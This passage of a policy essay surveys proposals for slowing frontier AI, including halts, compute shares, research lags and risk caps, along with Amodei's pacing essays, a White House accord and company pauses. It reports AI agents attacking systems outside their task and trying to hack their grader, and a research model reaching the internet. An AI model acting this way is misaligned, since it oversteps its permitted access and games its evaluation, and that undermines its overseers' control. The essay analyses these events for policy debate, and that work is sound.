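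These percentages understate the change because the total grew so much. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. The number with written comments rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the growth in reviewers. So reviewers commented on about as many pull requests each as before, and the extra code was mostly approved without comment or not reviewed by a human.

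The share of code changes that the company had to reverse did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. However, the reversal rate does not count code that works now but that nobody understands well enough to repair later.

Public AI research code is also getting less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for code written with and without AI. Among developers who run fleets of AI agents, the share of changes reviewed by people fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to under 30 percent. AI reviewers may help, but a survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no evidence that they solve the problem of having too much code to review. However, overloaded teams may be the most likely to adopt AI reviewers, which would make the tools look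 less useful than they are.

Simple arithmetic shows how checking limits useful speed. Suppose it takes a share r of the time that a piece of work needs, and AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole job then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (r + (1 − r) / k).

If checking takes 20 percent of the time and AI does the rest ten times faster, the job gets done 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than 5 times as fast. If checking takes half the time, the limit is 2 times. To exceed these limits, people have to check less, get better at checking, or trust AI to do it.

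Scientists face the same limit. For *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 American and British scientists, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Google DeepMind calls validation the new bottleneck in science. A longer list of ideas is still useful if scientists can pick out the best ones. Google's Co-Scientist proposes and ranks biomedical hypotheses, but experts still chose which ones to test in the laboratory, according to *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026).

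The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, say AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Their new rules, set out in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), allow authors to use AI but limit each author to five submissions and require a video in which an author explains the work. The conference still received 1,665 submissions, up from about 800 in previous years. The video is weak evidence of understanding, because an author could read out a script that AI wrote, but it does make somebody publicly responsible for knowing what the paper contains.

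People can also come to understand a result after AI has produced it. OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. According to Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, his colleague Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with other experts and with GPT-6 Astra, then explained it in public talks. AI helped them understand the proof, but they had already spent years working on such problems, and without people with that experience, nobody could have given the talks.

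### Does delay postpone the learning too?

OpenAI has long argued that society learns to live with AI through gradual release. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), Altman wrote that a gradual transition lets people experience the benefits and downsides for themselves while institutions and the economy adapt. If he is right, people get ready for a model by using it, so they will never be ready if developers hold it back until then.

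In a study of one software company, developers produced about 12 percent more when they first used AI and about 50 percent more after months of use. Announcing a target made little difference by itself. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. Productive developers may use AI more, so practice may not account for all of the gain. But it is hard to see how the company could have acquired these habits by waiting.

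The developers learned to produce more with AI, but their colleagues could not review three times as much code. The programmers who learned Trio with AI were worst at debugging, the skill they would most need to check AI's work. Teachers in Turkey who saw only the practice scores would have drawn the wrong conclusion. People learn from early use only if someone also measures what they can do without AI.

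Delaying a new model deprives people of less practice than Altman's argument implies, as long as they can keep using existing models. If a company releases a model six months late, its customers lose six months of experience with whatever is new about it, but they keep learning from the old one. Much of what they know about checking AI's work should carry over. When new models arrive quickly, people may have to relearn where AI fails before they have finished learning where the previous model fails.

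The argument for early release is stronger for institutions that have never used AI. A school that bans all chatbots can't find out which kind helps its pupils, and a hospital that waits for a perfect system won't find out whether using AI makes its doctors careless. Both can start with limited use and do some of the work without AI for comparison. The Polish centres noticed the drop in detection only because they switched the AI off on some days.

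## Which ways of slowing AI have been proposed and tried?

A school or hospital can decide for itself how much AI to use. Slowing the development of new models is harder, because the companies that build them are competing and outsiders see little of what they do. A rule that slows all of these companies has to be based on something inspectors can check.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested four such rules for the US government: a temporary halt, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, a lag on the models that companies use for AI research, and a cap on assessed risk.

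| Rule | What it slows | What inspectors check | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary halt | All training of frontier models | That every chip serves customers | Better models arrive late, and safety researchers lose their chips | Companies stockpile training data beforehand |
| Minimum compute shares | Training and experiments | How companies divide their chips | Rivals can read the published research | Companies pass off capability work as something else |
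| Lag on models used for research | AI's help in building AI | Which model did which work | Researchers use weaker tools | Staff disguise research as ordinary use |
| Cap on assessed risk | Work that assessors think is too dangerous | Whether the risk estimates are sound | Long preparation and scarce experts | Assessors misjudge the risk or give in to pressure |

The group would generally start with the halt, which needs almost no preparation, and replace it with better rules once the inspectors are ready.

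### Halting and rationing

The government could enforce a halt by requiring companies to use all their chips to serve outside customers. The companies would keep earning money but could not train new frontier models. They could still produce training data for later use, and their engineers could look for cheaper ways to run existing models.

A halt of this kind also takes chips away from safety researchers. In Gan's analysis, a pause helps mainly by giving those researchers more chips, so this kind of halt would waste much of the time it gains. The AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, but expects inspectors to have trouble telling it apart from capability research.

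Minimum compute shares avoid that problem by making companies publish the code and results of their safety research, apart from a few agreed exceptions. In the group's example, each company would use at least 70 percent of its chips for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving its models. A company could cheat by using its safety chips for capability research, but it would pay the whole cost and its competitors would get the published results for free.

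Companies will be reluctant to use their most valuable secrets in research they have to publish, so safety researchers may end up working with less relevant code. The group would start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it only if the rule produced useful safety research without advancing capabilities much.

Another loophole is that a company could sell AI services to a friendly firm, have that firm use them to produce training data, and then buy the data back. Under the proposal, companies would therefore agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

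### Keeping the newest models out of AI research

Under a lag rule, companies could train and sell any model, but they would have to wait before using a new one for AI research. The AI Futures Project suggests waiting nine months from the end of training. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, researchers would be using AI that can complete tasks only about 40 percent as long as the newest model can.

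The lag slows progress most when AI is speeding up research most. People who doubt that AI will soon build its own successors can therefore accept the rule, since they should expect it to slow progress only a little. Customers would also get new models before researchers could use them for AI development, giving the public time to find their faults. And if a model had dangerous goals, it would have had less opportunity to sabotage research or pass those goals on to its successor.

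Besides counting chips, inspectors would have to look at what a model had done and decide whether it was AI research. For example, an engineer would be allowed to ask a new model to fix a sales spreadsheet, but probably not to fix the program that filters training data.

### Capping the risk itself

Inspectors can verify chip counts and training dates, but these are only loosely related to danger. Suppose a company finds a safer way to build AI that needs ten times as many chips. A rule on chip shares would give the company no reason to use the safer method. A cap on assessed risk would give it one, because the cap allows safer companies to do more. The cap would also push a company to withdraw a model it caught trying to sabotage research, whereas under chip quotas the company could keep using the model as long as it met them.

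The risk is hard to measure. Outside assessors would have to forecast the chance that something that has never happened will happen within a particular period. The AI Futures Project suggests averaging their estimates. If three assessors said 0.2, 0.5 and 5 percent, the average would be 1.9 percent. That exceeds the group's example of a 1 percent monthly cap, so the company would have to slow down, even though two of the three assessors put the risk well below the cap. The company would have a strong motive to press the third assessor for a lower estimate, and an official who disliked the company could just as easily press the other two for higher ones.

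A cap of 1 percent would also allow a lot of risk. American aviation rules limit the chance of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. A risk of 1 percent a month is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and several companies would be taking that risk at once.

In August the group thought a well-run cap on risk would be the best of the four rules. It has since lost confidence in the idea, at least for now. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes on the group's behalf that it prefers a limit on the computing power companies use for AI research.

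### Amodei's two essays

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because safety research on that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gives two reasons why companies should slow down now.

One is that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build the next generation of AI. The other is that OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. A group of AI agents worked together, attacked systems that had nothing to do with their task, and tried to hack the program grading them. They did little damage, but Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

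He proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some agreements of this kind are legally difficult, so governments would have to support them.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China, and keep their controls on chip exports.

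Amodei believes that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, and that companies could gain this time without giving up America's lead over China. But he estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A two-year delay would therefore preserve that lead only if China slowed down too, or if export controls held it back much more than they have so far.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law. Besides the compulsory testing he already supported, it would include compulsory risk assessments, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and a general power to control the pace of frontier AI development. The government could stop a company from training a model or using it internally, as well as from selling it.

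The speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to distinguish the routine help that AI already gives, such as writing code to filter data, from a future in which models build their successors without human involvement. The wording leaves a gap, because a company could make many small improvements and argue that none was significant.

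States could still pass stricter laws in most areas, and a company that obeyed the federal law could still be sued for harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, quotes the passages.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei on both points and adds that lawsuits alone cannot give companies the right incentives.

Other critics object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that keep it ahead. This is a good reason not to let companies set the pace among themselves, but it counts less against a law that Congress writes and a public agency enforces, which Amodei proposes in his second essay.

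### The White House accord

On 29 September, about two weeks after the first essay, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

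- Internal controls track what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and in use. They cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

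The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text leaves room for later laws but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

None of the four layers limits how fast a company trains its next model. But the accord could make a later limit easier to enforce, because auditors who already know a company's systems could more easily check how it uses its chips. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

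### What companies have done

OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their work. In the table, "pretraining" means the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast amounts of text. "Reinforcement learning" is a later stage that rewards the model for doing tasks well.

| Company | What it paused or delayed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, announced on 18 August | Two weeks |
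| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September | 11 days |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to January | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model for capability research | 14 days per model |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve |

Axios reported the August pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused in September after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and that it resumed on 1 October. Its frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

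Amodei says Anthropic delayed training a stronger model because it first wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of its models. The delay did not follow an incident. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capability work to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

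The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require. This fits his view that a company can do more when its rivals must do the same, but it also means Anthropic has tested only a mild version of his proposal.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one LessWrong reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now has evaluators with employee-like access at Anthropic. They could settle the question if they were allowed to publish how the company used its chips before and during the delay.

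Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Investors may have expected the delay to cost little, or thought that better security was worth the wait.

### How six weeks can become three days

Lifland reports a forecast that Anthropic's training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think their model slightly underestimates the effect. The predicted effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run and did not stop its research.

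Delaying the start of pretraining by six weeks can delay the finished model by less than that. Suppose pretraining would have taken 12 weeks. During the delay, researchers keep improving their methods and the company keeps adding chips, so the run takes only nine weeks once it starts. The model is then three weeks late.

Dangerous capabilities may depend on several more rounds of research after that model. If the new model would have made research 15 percent faster, having it three weeks late costs

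21 × 0.15 ≈ 3 days

of research. The delay would be much longer if the company had also stopped its experiments, or if the delayed model were itself the dangerous one.

A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model. The forecasts below are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that companies comply throughout the period of rapid progress.

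| Measure | Forecast delay |
|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before each model helps with AI research | About 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The last row also assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements, which Lifland calls generous.

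Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because a delay can erase much of one company's lead and still barely change when the world gets dangerous AI. Gan estimates that three days of ordinary safety research would remove less than 1 percent of later danger. If Anthropic's decision makes AI noticeably safer, it will probably be mainly because of the 100 employees who changed jobs and the better security.

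### Slow down, halt, ban or carry on?

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop building advanced AI if it no longer believed that.

His position is strongest against a company stopping alone, since less careful rivals would continue the work. A LessWrong reader gave a rough example in which AI has an 80 percent chance of going well with Anthropic among the leaders but only 60 percent without it, so stopping alone would add 20 percentage points to the risk. But employees of any company could pick similar numbers to favour their own. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic also makes its rivals hurry when it competes for the lead. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, and that a company can raise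 standards from behind, though less effectively.

None of this counts against a halt that binds everyone. Amodei also calls today's models an almost endless gold mine for safety research. That supports a halt as much as a slowdown, because researchers could study those models during a halt. Eventually, though, they would need stronger models to find out which lessons still apply.

The AI Futures Project wants to halt AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. The group's position was less firm in August, when some members thought aggressive pacing would clearly do good immediately and others thought it would make little difference.

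Lifland argues that making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any American lead, so only an international agreement can provide enough time. The AI Futures Project also thinks a halt would harm America less than it seems. It puts America's lead at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up because Chinese companies rely on American models and methods. American companies also cannot yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing might produce a dangerous system that China then steals.

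One objection is that China could draw out the talks while it catches up. The group replies that the United States can speed up again if Chinese dominance becomes imminent, but by then the United States would have lost much of its lead. A sudden international halt would also be hard to verify, and without preparation each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips. If the agreement collapsed, a country could use those idle chips to advance quickly, so the group has proposed a safeguard it calls "mutually assured compute destruction".

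Some people go further and support a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute would lift the ban only when scientists and the public are satisfied. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, describe a related campaign, Team Human, which demands an international agreement to slow AI down.

A ban has a clear advantage over a fixed delay because it lasts until people know how to control the technology, whereas a delay may expire before then. Some supporters accept that a ban would mean giving up useful AI and America's technological lead, and that inspections could expose secrets, but they think racing is worse. Critics can reply that scientists may never agree about the safety of a system nobody is allowed to build, which would make a temporary ban permanent. Supporters would need to say what evidence of safety would be enough, short of building the system.

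Opponents of any slowdown want companies to deal with specific dangers and otherwise press ahead. Trump has vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he expects to surpass the Industrial Revolution, and he credits its developers with "unbelievable growth". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that safety and innovation go together because "safety is how trust is earned". Customers have good reason to avoid a product that leaks their data or attacks their computers, and a company can fix such faults without delaying all its other work.

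But customers cannot judge the dangers of a model they have never seen. Basu recounts that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models nine days before the signing. No law required it to stop, but it did so only after a research model had reached the internet.
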